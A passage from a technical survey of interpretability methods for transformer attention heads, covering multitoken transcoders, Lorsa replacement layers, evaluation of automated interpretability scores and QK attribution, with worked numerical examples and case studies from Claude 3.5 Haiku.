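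| Destination token | Head A's attention to "Potter" | Head B's attention to "Potter" | Mixed weight | Feature at destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Potter" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| "and" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second "Harry" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 1.44 |

At the second "Harry", the transcoder adds $1.44\,d_k$ to its prediction. If $d_k$ raises the logit of "Potter", the feature has performed induction for one word. Either head alone would also carry some of the feature to the other two tokens, but the negative loading on head B cancels the small amount from head A. A single original head cannot produce this cancellation because its attention weights are never negative.

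Anthropic's toy model of five units in two heads mixes patterns in the same way, so Jermyn and colleagues treat the transcoder's performance as a rough proxy for attention superposition.

Using the original layer's attention patterns does not limit how accurate the transcoder can be. If we ignore layer normalization, the transcoder could copy any attention layer exactly with two features for each entry of each head's value vector, one for positive values and one for negative, each with a loading of 1 on that head and 0 on the others. For 12 heads with 64 entries each, this takes 1,536 features, 768 of them active at each source token. This copy would not help explain the layer, because its features are just the entries of the original value vectors. A transcoder is useful only if it approximates the layer's output with far fewer active features.

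### Training and the features it found

Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer, each on a single layer. Writing $a_k(j) = w_k \cdot x_j + b_k$ for the encoder's value before the ReLU, the loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j,k} \text{ReLU}(a_k(j)) + \mu \sum_{j,k} \text{ReLU}(-a_k(j)).$$

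The first L1 penalty, with weight $\lambda$, is the usual one on active features. The second, with weight $\mu$, applies when the encoder's value is negative, to avoid dead units. If $a_k(j)$ is negative at every token, the feature is always off, and the reconstruction error provides no training signal to change it. The second penalty still pulls $a_k(j)$ up towards zero until the feature begins to activate.

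The two penalties also affect how often a feature is active. Suppose it is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and ignore the reconstruction error. The first penalty pushes the bias $b_k$ down with strength $\lambda p$, and the second pushes it up with strength $\mu(1-p)$. They balance at one active token in 10,000 when $\mu$ is about 10,000 times smaller than $\lambda$. In practice, the team often set $\mu$ many orders of magnitude smaller.

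To save computation, the transcoder moves only a limited number of features, those with the largest total activation over the text. Because this total includes later tokens, they can affect the output at earlier ones, which never happens in a language model. The team set the limit high enough that it mattered only early in training.

Many features had attention patterns that were easy to interpret. One attends to surprising items. In a long list of 1s with a few 2s, it attends to the 2s, and in repetitive code it attends to the first place where the repetition breaks. This kind of feature would be hard to find by sorting texts by token, because whether a token is surprising depends on its context.

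Another feature tracks emotional tone in passages where a negative sentiment is about to be negated. It writes a positive value until the reversal and a negative value afterwards. An SAE unit cannot change sign this way because its activation is never negative. In a multitoken transcoder, the encoder activation is also never negative, but the mixed pattern can be negative. The feature's value changes sign when attention shifts from heads with positive loadings to heads with negative ones.

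A third kind attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. If the two weights are 1 and −1, the feature's value at token $i$ is $f_k(i) - f_k(i-1)$. For example, encoder activations of 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 become 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, so the feature marks the first token of an active stretch and the first token after it. Jermyn and colleagues compare this to an edge detector in vision. They found the pattern often but were not sure what the model uses it for.

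When the transcoder predicted the residual stream after the whole layer, many features attended only to the current token, as expected of features that stand in for the MLP. Far fewer did so when it predicted the attention output alone. The few that remained suggest that attention heads also do some computation within a single token.

These examples were selected rather than randomly sampled. The team presents the work as preliminary, comparable to results someone might share for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

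### Learning where and what together

A multitoken transcoder learns what to move and where to move it in the same training run. Learning both together is worthwhile only if the model sends particular kinds of information along particular routes. Otherwise, researchers could train an ordinary SAE on the residual stream and move its features through the heads afterwards. Jermyn and colleagues compared their transcoders with two versions of this simpler procedure.

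The first baseline moved each SAE feature through the single head that moved it most in the given text. The team then inspected transcoder features and SAE features on the same texts. The transcoder features looked somewhat cleaner, but the difference was not large, and the team counted it as only weak evidence for coupling.

The comparison also gave each method an advantage. Each SAE feature was limited to one head, which favoured the transcoder because it can combine several. But that head was chosen separately for each text, which helped the SAE, since a transcoder feature keeps the same loadings across all texts. The team had not yet tried moving SAE features through all the heads.

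The second baseline, which gave a quantitative result, used one encoder with two decoders. The first decoder reconstructed the encoder's input, as in an ordinary SAE. The second belonged to a multitoken transcoder in which each feature could use only one original head. Training alternated between the two tasks on the same texts, but only the SAE task updated the encoder. The transcoder part therefore had to learn routes for features that came from SAE training, without regard to attention. The team compared this model with single-head transcoders, which had the same restriction but trained their own encoders.

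The jointly trained model's features were much harder to interpret. Many attended broadly, and others had several unrelated meanings. Its reconstruction error was somewhat lower only when very few features were active, where the error was high anyway. Otherwise it was about equal or substantially higher. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the two conditions are probably coupled and should be studied together.

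One plausible reason is that a fixed set of SAE features cannot separate the different routes by which heads move the same information. Suppose one head carries "this token is Sally" to the next token and another carries it to a later mention of her. A transcoder can learn a feature for each route, with the same encoder direction but different head loadings. An SAE has no reason to learn the same direction twice, so a single feature has to cover both routes.

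But some of the transcoder's advantage could come simply from ignoring information that the attention layer never moves, even if the layer sent everything else along the same routes. The residual stream holds much information of this kind, and an SAE uses features to represent all of it. A transcoder that trains its own encoder can use those features for what the layer does move.

### Compared with attention output SAEs

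For most purposes, Jermyn and colleagues prefer multitoken transcoders to attention output SAEs. A transcoder feature has one activation at the source token and another at the destination, while an SAE feature has only the one at the destination. Researchers can therefore see both what information a transcoder feature reads and where that information goes.

The transcoder feature's loading vector also fixes how the feature is assigned to heads, whereas the heads that activate an SAE unit can differ from one text to the next.

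SAEs are more convenient to train than multitoken transcoders. They need the activations of only one token at a time, so a batch can mix tokens from many texts. A multitoken transcoder needs whole texts and the attention patterns of every head in the layer.

Like attention output SAEs, multitoken transcoders don't explain why the heads attend where they do. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) add in *HeadVis* that both methods give each learned unit a single output direction. A behaviour that moves many kinds of information in the same way, such as copying whatever token followed the current one the last time it appeared, therefore splits into many units, although it might be easier to understand as one.

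Kamath and colleagues considered using multitoken transcoders to trace computations through a whole model. These appealed to them because a single layer's heads carry each feature, whereas the number of possible paths between ordinary transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They chose SAEs on the residual stream instead, because replacing attention layers let errors build up from layer to layer.

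### A separate encoder for each head

Multitoken transcoders let a feature combine heads freely, whereas *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) restricts every learned unit to one head. Liu and colleagues wanted to find the heads that read text within images in CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. Such text can mislead CLIP, which can mistake a cat for a goose if someone writes "Goose" across the picture.

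Their head-decomposed sparse transcoder has one encoder $W_h$ for each head's output $z^h$ and a single decoder for all of them:

$$f = \text{TopK}\big([W_1 z^1; \dots; W_H z^H] + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The transcoder's target is the layer's output $W_O z$. Because its encoders take the heads' finished outputs as input, it carries nothing between tokens. Its input and target differ only by a linear map, which makes it more like an attention output SAE than a multitoken transcoder. Liu and colleagues trained it on the last fifth of the layers of five CLIP image models, with 16 units for every entry of $z$ and 128 units active at a time.

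To measure how much is lost by keeping the heads separate, they also trained shared dictionaries of the same size on the concatenated head outputs. The table gives the range across layers for two of the models, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-H/14.

| Fraction of variance unexplained | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 0.068–0.094 | 0.107–0.214 |
| One encoder per head | 0.088–0.120 | 0.136–0.258 |

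The shared dictionary's error was about 17% to 23% lower, but its units mixed contributions from many heads. The most important head supplied only 10% to 14% of a typical unit, compared with 6% to 8% under an even split, so it makes little sense to assign such a unit to one head.

Using separate encoders improved one method of finding heads that respond to text. The method scores how closely the images that activate a unit resemble one another. If they have only writing in common, the unit probably responds to text. Liu and colleagues ranked heads by this score and compared the ranking with the measured effect of suppressing each head. On ViT-B/16, the rank correlation was 0.71 with separate encoders and 0.49 with the shared one. On ViT-H/14, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.12, respectively.

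Suppressing the selected heads raised average accuracy across the five models from 45.6% to 82.4% on photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes, and lowered it by one point on ordinary images. A second score, based on images with added text, worked about equally well with either dictionary, and a ranking that used no dictionary worked about as well.

Separate encoders guarantee only that each unit reads from a single head, not that it has a single meaning, although Liu and colleagues argue that they guarantee both. If the head is polysemantic, one unit can still respond to two unrelated things. The design also splits any attention unit that the model spreads over several heads. Such spreading would produce the higher reconstruction error, but the error is weak evidence for it, since an encoder with fewer restrictions should fit better anyway.

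## Low-rank sparse attention as a replacement layer

A replacement layer is an attention layer with far more heads than the original, trained to produce the same output from the same input, in the hope that each head will do a single job. It computes its own attention patterns, whereas attention output SAEs and multitoken transcoders both use the original heads' patterns.

### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

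Before they turned to multitoken transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide attention layer to minimize the squared error against an original layer's output. They counted each head of the wide layer as one attention unit. Squared error alone does not favour simple heads, so they added a penalty on complicated ones. In some variants they also pushed each head to attend to few tokens.

The penalty uses the nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions). A matrix that responds to only a few directions has few nonzero singular values, so penalizing the nuclear norm favours matrices of low rank. Each head of the replacement layer pays

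$$\big( \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_* \big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1 .$$

Jermyn and colleagues wanted this penalty to give each independent skip-trigram (a pattern such as "keep … in" followed by "mind") its own head, with QK and OV circuits of rank one. They wanted induction to stay in a single head, even though its QK circuit has to match many different tokens and its OV circuit has to copy many.

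The exponent $\beta$ has to lie between 1/2 and 1 for the penalty to be lower when skip-trigrams are in separate heads and when an induction head is kept whole. Suppose every singular value is 1. Ten skip-trigrams in ten separate heads have a total penalty of 10. If one head holds all ten, both of its norms are 10 and its penalty is $100^\beta$, which is more than 10 whenever $\beta$ is above 1/2. An induction head with ten QK directions and ten OV directions also has a penalty of $100^\beta$. Splitting it into ten heads, each with the whole QK circuit and one OV direction, gives a total penalty of $10 \times 10^\beta$, which is more than $100^\beta$ whenever $\beta$ is below 1. At $\beta = 0.75$, merging the skip-trigrams raises the penalty from 10 to 31.6, and splitting the induction head raises it from 31.6 to 56.2.

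Computing nuclear norms at every training step takes a lot of compute. Penalizing the squared weights in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ takes much less and has the same effect, because the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given $W_{QK}$ is twice the nuclear norm of $W_{QK}$.

The team found heads for specific skip-trigrams and heads that appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Their best guess is that they had not optimized the training well. Running many heads efficiently was difficult, and the loss could take several forms, each with several settings to tune. They also had no clear quantitative measure for comparing replacement layers. They still think the approach can probably work, though not easily, and they moved on to experiments that each isolate one part of the problem.

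### How a Lorsa layer works

He and colleagues released low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) in April 2025, and the machine learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2026. Lorsa is also a wide attention layer that imitates an original one, but it needs no penalty to keep its heads simple, because the architecture fixes the rank of every OV circuit at one and a top-K rule limits how many heads are active at each token. This design removes many of the choices that had slowed Anthropic's team, and it lets researchers compare two Lorsa layers with the same number of active heads by their reconstruction error.

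The fixed rank follows from the assumption that a model stores each feature as one direction in the residual stream. A Lorsa head reads one direction, or a few features that overlap with it, and writes one direction. Anthropic's penalty would have kept induction in one head that copies many kinds of information, but Lorsa, like a multitoken transcoder, has to split it into many units.

Lorsa heads come in groups, and all heads in a group share one query matrix and one key matrix. Each group computes its attention pattern $A^g$ from these matrices in the same way as an original head. Head $h$ in group $g$ then computes

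$$v_j^h = w_v^h \cdot x_j, \qquad z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{g}\, v_j^h .$$

In an original head, the value $v_j^h$ and the average $z_i^h$ are vectors. In a Lorsa head, each is a single number, because $w_v^h$ is a single vector. The layer then compares all its heads at token $i$, keeps the set $S_i$ of the $K$ heads with the largest $z_i^h$, and adds up their outputs:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{h \in S_i} z_i^h\, w_o^h .$$

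Training minimizes the mean squared error between $\hat y_i$ and the original layer's output. He et al. rescale each $w_o^h$ to length 1 and move its original length into $w_v^h$, which leaves the output unchanged and makes $z_i^h$ the strength of the head's contribution. They also set negative activations to zero, but this hardly affected training because the top $K$ activations were almost always positive. *Llamascopium*, a software package from OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team that developed Lorsa, can also train sparse dictionaries with other selection rules, such as JumpReLU.

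Take the three tokens "Harry", "Potter", "Harry" and a Lorsa head that performs induction for "Potter" alone. The numbers are invented. The head's value vector reads "the current token is Potter", so $v_j$ is 3 at "Potter" and −0.5 at both "Harry" tokens. At the second "Harry", the scaled attention scores for the three tokens are 0, 2.08 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 8 and 1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The activation is

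$$z = 0.1 \times (-0.5) + 0.8 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = -0.05 + 2.4 - 0.05 = 2.3 .$$

| Current token | Weight on first "Harry" | Weight on "Potter" | Weight on second "Harry" | Activation $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "Harry" | 1 | | | −0.5 |
| "Potter" | 0.9 | 0.1 | | −0.15 |
| Second "Harry" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The "Potter" head has a negative activation at the first two tokens and is inactive there. At the second "Harry", its activation is 2.3. Suppose $K$ is 2 and the next largest activations in the layer are 1.2 and 0.9. The layer keeps the heads with activations 2.3 and 1.2 and drops the rest, so the "Potter" head adds $2.3\,w_o$ to the output.

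The three terms of the sum (−0.05, 2.4 and −0.05) show how much of the activation came from each source token. He and colleagues call this the head's z pattern, and it corresponds to direct feature attribution for an attention output SAE. But an SAE unit can draw on several original heads, each with its own attention pattern, while a Lorsa head has only one pattern. There is therefore a single QK circuit to examine to find out why the Lorsa head attended to "Potter", even if several heads in the original layer did this together.

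### Sizes

He et al. trained a Lorsa layer for every attention layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 800 million tokens for each model, in sequences of 256 tokens for Pythia and 1,024 for Llama.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
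| Length of queries and keys | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in the Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

The Lorsa layer for Pythia-160M describes each token's output with 64 numbers, one from each active head. The original layer has only 12 heads, but each outputs 64 numbers, for a total of 768.

Sharing QK circuits between heads makes Lorsa layers of this width practical. In Pythia-160M, a Lorsa head with its own QK circuit would need 130 vectors (64 for queries, 64 for keys, one for the value and one for the output). When 64 heads share one QK circuit, the average falls to four vectors per head. Without sharing, a single Lorsa layer would have about 600 million parameters, nearly four times as many as the whole model. Even with sharing, the Lorsa layers for Llama-3.1-8B have more than 16 billion parameters in total, about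 twice as many as the model itself.

Both models encode word order by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on their positions, and Lorsa applies the same rotation. In Llama-3.1-8B, several heads also share one set of keys and values to save memory. Lorsa omits this sharing, and He and colleagues saw no harm from the change.

Neuronpedia hosts the 2026 Lorsa layers for Qwen3-1.7B, which have about 16,000 heads with 64 active per token. OpenMOSS combines these layers with MLP transcoders to trace computations through the whole model.

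### How far the QK circuits can shrink

He et al. would have preferred to make the QK circuits one-dimensional as well, so that a head would attend to an earlier token because of one feature of that token and one feature of the current token. They tested queries and keys with fewer dimensions on Pythia-160M, keeping the parameter count at four times that of the original layer. Reconstruction became much worse below 64 dimensions, the number in the original heads, for both 256-token and 1,024-token texts.

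The constant budget corresponds to about 3,000 Lorsa heads, each with four vectors on average. These heads share 48 QK circuits at length 64, while each has its own at length 1. The shorter circuits did worse despite being far more numerous, which suggests that some attention units depend on many features at once. Induction is an obvious candidate, because its QK circuit has to compare the current token with a separate "previous token is X" feature for each possible X.

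In another test, He and colleagues varied how many heads share a QK circuit. Moderate sharing reduced accuracy only slightly and saved many parameters, but accuracy dropped sharply when the Lorsa layer had fewer separate QK circuits than the original layer had heads. The team's current documentation, OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, accordingly recommends queries and keys of the same dimension as the original ones and at least as many QK circuits as there are original heads.

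These two limits raise the suspicion that Lorsa merely relearns the original QK circuits. He and colleagues tested this by starting Lorsa's query and key weights in three different ways:

| Query and key weights | Fraction of variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and frozen | 12.4% |

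They conclude that training finds QK weights with information that the original ones lack. With frozen copies of the original weights, every Lorsa head has to use the attention pattern of one original head, and the layer still explains 87.6% of the variance, compared with 88.8% for the best alternative. This gap supports their conclusion, but it is small. If most attention units needed patterns that no original head has, freezing should have lowered the explained variance more. The result fits a milder conclusion, that the original patterns are adequate for most of the output and new ones improve a small part of it.

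Starting from copied weights instead of random ones also made little difference in the test, with final results 0.1 percentage points apart. But OpenMOSS now strongly recommends starting from the original weights. One reason is to reduce dead units, which made up most of the heads in the 2025 Lorsa layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that a better starting point leaves fewer dead units.

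### Reconstruction compared with autoencoders

He and colleagues compared Lorsa with TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-160M, varying the number of parameters and active units. Both methods improved similarly with size, but Lorsa had higher error for the same number of parameters and active units. The same was generally true across the layers of both models.

Part of the gap comes from how the two methods are compared. An SAE unit needs two vectors, one to read and one to write, while a Lorsa head needs four on average, so an SAE with the same number of parameters has twice as many units. Lorsa's task is also harder, because it has to compute where to attend and predict the output from the residual stream at all earlier tokens, while the SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct.

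Lorsa's error reflects both outputs that a sparse sum of directions cannot express and attention patterns that its QK circuits failed to reproduce. The SAE's units do not explain where the heads attend, so a lower error does not make the SAE a better account of attention.

### Automated interpretability scores

Because each layer has 6,000 heads, too many to inspect by hand, He and colleagues used an automated procedure that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, with the language model GPT-4o in place of a human judge. GPT-4o first reads eight texts in which a head is strongly active, with each token's activation marked, and writes a one-sentence explanation. It then receives eight texts without the activations, four in which the head is strongly active and four chosen at random, and uses the explanation to predict a value from 0 to 10 for every token. If the explanation is good, the predictions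 correlate with the real activations.

They repeated the procedure on z patterns, asking GPT-4o to explain and predict which earlier tokens contributed to a head's activation at a given token. For the SAEs, they used direct feature attribution instead of the z pattern.

Lorsa was compared with SAEs of the same size on two kinds of score in each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, for a total of 24 comparisons, each based on 100 units per method. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. If neither method were better, Lorsa would win at least six of nine significant comparisons about a quarter of the time, so these results do not show that it is better. He and colleagues describe the outcome as parity in the conference version.

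Scores for both methods fell in the deeper layers. The preprint suggests that the units there may be more polysemantic, or that GPT-4o may struggle with patterns that depend on distant tokens. The scores cannot distinguish a bad unit from a good one that is hard to describe.

### What the scores can prove

Parity with SAEs on interpretability scores is reassuring only if those scores reflect what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomized the weights, in some versions keeping the trained token embeddings. They then trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of the original and randomized models and scored 100 units from each SAE.

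The main score came from a task called fuzzing, in which a language model reads an explanation of a unit and texts with some tokens marked, then judges whether the unit is active on the marked tokens. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped. The score fell to about chance in a control where each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

This control suggests that high scores can come from units that respond to single words. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and most words are rare in ordinary text. An SAE can therefore find a unit for "Potter" in a network that has learned nothing about the word, and a language model will explain that unit correctly. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained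 models but stayed low in the randomized ones, whose units mostly responded to one token or a few.

The finding applies only partly to Lorsa. Heap and colleagues studied the residual stream, and they used fuzzing because predicting activations token by token, as He and colleagues did, takes more compute. Model size also matters, because in the smallest models the randomized versions scored clearly lower than the trained ones, and Pythia-160M is near the small end of the range. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

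A head can also get a high z-pattern score without attending selectively. In the "Potter" example, suppose the head's QK circuit gave all three tokens the same weight of one third. The contributions at the second "Harry" would be −0.17, 1.0 and −0.17. The z pattern would still be largest at "Potter", and GPT-4o could still explain and predict it, because the value vector alone picks out the word. The natural control would be a Lorsa layer trained to imitate a randomized attention layer, but He and colleagues compared Lorsa only with SAEs.

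More recent work has randomized the dictionary instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B with either the encoder or the decoder directions frozen at random values, or with the decoder directions kept close to their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The decoder directions kept close to their starting values still had room to learn. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values, so a direction of length 1 could have a learned perpendicular component of up to 0.6.

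The same team built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered just 7% to 9% of the true directions and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. The TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them when every direction was equally common. Lorsa uses the same kind of selection rule as the TopK SAE, which is mildly encouraging. But even the TopK SAE missed most of the rarer directions, so a Lorsa layer that explains 89% of the variance may still have missed many attention units.

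Researchers can design better scores when they know in advance which concepts to look for. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE units to existing human labels of image contents. The scores dropped sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Attention units have no such labels, so the nearest substitute is a set of heads whose functions researchers have established by other means. Lorsa recovers several of these, including induction heads.

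### Heads that share a QK circuit

He et al. consider shared QK circuits a significant limitation of Lorsa because they make it doubtful that each head can be understood independently. They acknowledge that a group of Lorsa heads with the same QK circuit is almost the same as a single original head, apart from the sparsity rule. They still call the members separate heads because their functions are often related but distinct, though in some groups the functions show no clear relation.

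Suppose the "Potter" head shares its attention pattern with a neighbour in the same group that reads "the current token is a surname", with values of 0, 1.5 and 0. At the second "Harry", the neighbour's activation is $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$. If a change in the text lowers the attention score for "Potter" from 2.08 to 0, all weights become one third. The "Potter" head then falls from 2.3 to 0.67 and its neighbour from 1.2 to 0.5. Any change to the shared attention pattern affects both heads, unless the values of one at the tokens involved happen to cancel.

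Sharing can also bring back the errors of polysemantic heads, such as "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Suppose a Lorsa layer has one head for "mind" and another for "bay", both of which read "keep". If they share a QK circuit, both attend to "keep" equally strongly after "in" and after "at", so both activate in both cases. The top-K rule does not help, because both activations are strong. The layer can separate the phrases only if the heads are in groups with different QK circuits. Lorsa has eight times as many QK circuits as Pythia-160M has heads per layer, so it has more groups in which to place them, but training does not guarantee that it will separate them.

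For other behaviours, sharing a QK circuit is appropriate. Induction for "Potter" and induction for "you" attend by the same rule and differ only in what they copy. A group of such heads with one QK circuit comes close to the single high-rank induction head that Anthropic's penalty was supposed to produce. Sharing causes problems when it joins heads that attend by different rules.

That risk depends on the size of the groups. The 2025 layers had 64 Lorsa heads per QK circuit for Pythia-160M and 128 for Llama-3.1-8B. The example settings for Qwen3-1.7B in OpenMOSS's documentation specify 65,536 Lorsa heads but only 16 QK circuits, which is also the number of original attention heads in each layer of the model. With these settings, 4,096 Lorsa heads share each attention pattern.

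## Explaining where attention goes in terms of features

A Lorsa head computes its own attention pattern, but its QK circuit has 64 or 128 dimensions, so why it attended to one token and not another remains unexplained. Attention output SAEs and multitoken transcoders do not address this at all.

Explaining where attention goes matters most when the task consists entirely of choosing a token. When asked what year World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, picks option B from a list of three years. An attribution graph (a map of how a model's features influence one another) with frozen attention patterns shows that a "B" feature on the token "B" raised the logit of "B" at the end of the text. The graph would show the same thing if the model had picked the letter at random. The fact that the war ended in 1945 affects the answer through the attention patterns,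 which the graph treats as constants.

### Expanding a score into feature pairs

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues described QK attribution, a method that fills this gap. It uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is linear in the residual stream at the current token and, separately, in the residual stream at the source token. If a dictionary decomposes each of these vectors into a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features.

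Suppose a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gives

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + c + e_i ,$$

where $f_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$ at token $i$, $d_a$ is its direction, $c$ is the autoencoder's bias and $e_i$ is its reconstruction error. Substituting this for both vectors in $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiplying out gives

$$\begin{aligned} x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = {} & \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b \\ & + \sum_a f_a(i)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\,(c + e_j) + \sum_b f_b(j)\; (c + e_i)^\top W_{QK}\, d_b \\ & + (c + e_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(c + e_j). \end{aligned}$$

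The first line contains the interactions between query-side and key-side features. The factor $d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b$ depends only on the weights, and the two activations depend on the text. The remaining lines contain every term with a bias or an error. The terms add up exactly to the score if one first replaces layer normalization with a linear approximation at the values it took on this text. With 100 active features at each token, each score has 10,000 feature pairs, and researchers read the list from the largest term down.

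One prompt for Haiku mentions visits to "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends at "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The table shows how one head's score between the second "Mary" (the query) and "Sue" (the key) might break down. The numbers are invented, and activations are in brackets.

| Query side ↓ / key side → | "Previous token was Mary" (2) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | Bias and error | Sum |
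|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Current token is Mary" (2) | 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1.5) | 1.5 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1.5 × 1 × 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Bias and error | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

The four feature pairs contribute 4.5 of the 4.9. Nearly all of this comes from the two matching pairs, and the cross terms are close to zero. The real attributions had the same pattern, so the head applies two separate tests. If it applied only one, multiplying a general query strength by a general key strength, the product of the two cross terms would equal the product of the two matching terms. In this example, the first product is −0.03 and the second is 4.8. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. They found further interactions, including one between the query-side bias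 and key-side features for names in general, which raises these heads' attention to names regardless of the query.

### Cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

The simplest case is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". This is induction, and both of its steps depended on more than matching tokens. The heads that copied "Aunt" to the first "Sally" paired a query feature for first names with a key feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The heads that copied "Sally" to the second "Aunt" attended to it both as a name and as the name of an aunt or uncle.

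To test this, the team suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the token "Sally", but only where the QK circuits of the relevant heads read them. The values those heads could copy stayed the same. Haiku stopped performing induction and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, perhaps because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

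In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), the heads that turned "small" into "large" responded to a query feature for opposites and a key feature for adjectives. Suppressing the query feature made Haiku start offering synonyms of "petit".

For the question about World War II, the important key-side feature was "correct answer", active on the tokens of option B. It interacted with the query-side bias, so these heads attend more to correct answers in any text. It also interacted with query features that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due. Weakening "correct answer" on option B's tokens and adding it to those of A or C changed the model's choice. "Correct answer" seems to arise from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but the explanation is incomplete because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

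Kamath and colleagues examined how Haiku decides whether a banana is yellow. Some heads, called concordance heads, attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, while discordance heads did so when they clashed. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and "red" and "banana" had the opposite effect. Surprisingly, there was no clear evidence that the model recalled the colour of a banana and compared it with the colour in the question. The features on "banana" differed little between the "yellow" and "red" questions in any way that would explain the answer. The answer depended on which heads attended to those features, so an analysis with frozen attention patterns would have missed the comparison.

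Replacing some "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads moved attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". The scaled output of a single head was sometimes enough to change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger interventions, which may mean that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of the statement and that every check has to succeed. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, using a query feature for numbers that are 5 apart. Again, the model didn't seem to calculate the sum before checking it.

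These are a few selected prompts, and the heads may do other things on other prompts. The interventions are still good evidence about these prompts, because changing only the inputs to the QK circuits changed the answers.

### Rhymes and other fuzzy matches

QK attribution can also show that two heads with the same output attend for different reasons. Luger and colleagues found a head in Haiku that, in a poem, attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head would pair "current token is X" with "previous token was X", but this head pairs a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Its OV circuit reads "current token is a line break" and writes "say a line break", just as in literal induction. Only the QK circuit differs, matching similar sounds instead of identical tokens, so a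 dictionary of attention outputs would describe this head and a literal one in the same way. Other heads match a word with its translation, or "aunt" with "uncle".

Another head tends to attend from a place to something that does not belong to it. The team wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country when one of them is not. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The QK circuit reversed the similarity between countries and their cities. After subtracting averages, their residual stream vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but the head's query and key vectors had one of −0.47.

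The same head's attention can look incomprehensible on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". QK attribution traced this attention to an "Ivory Coast" feature at the query and a "Zambian" feature that an earlier head had written at the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

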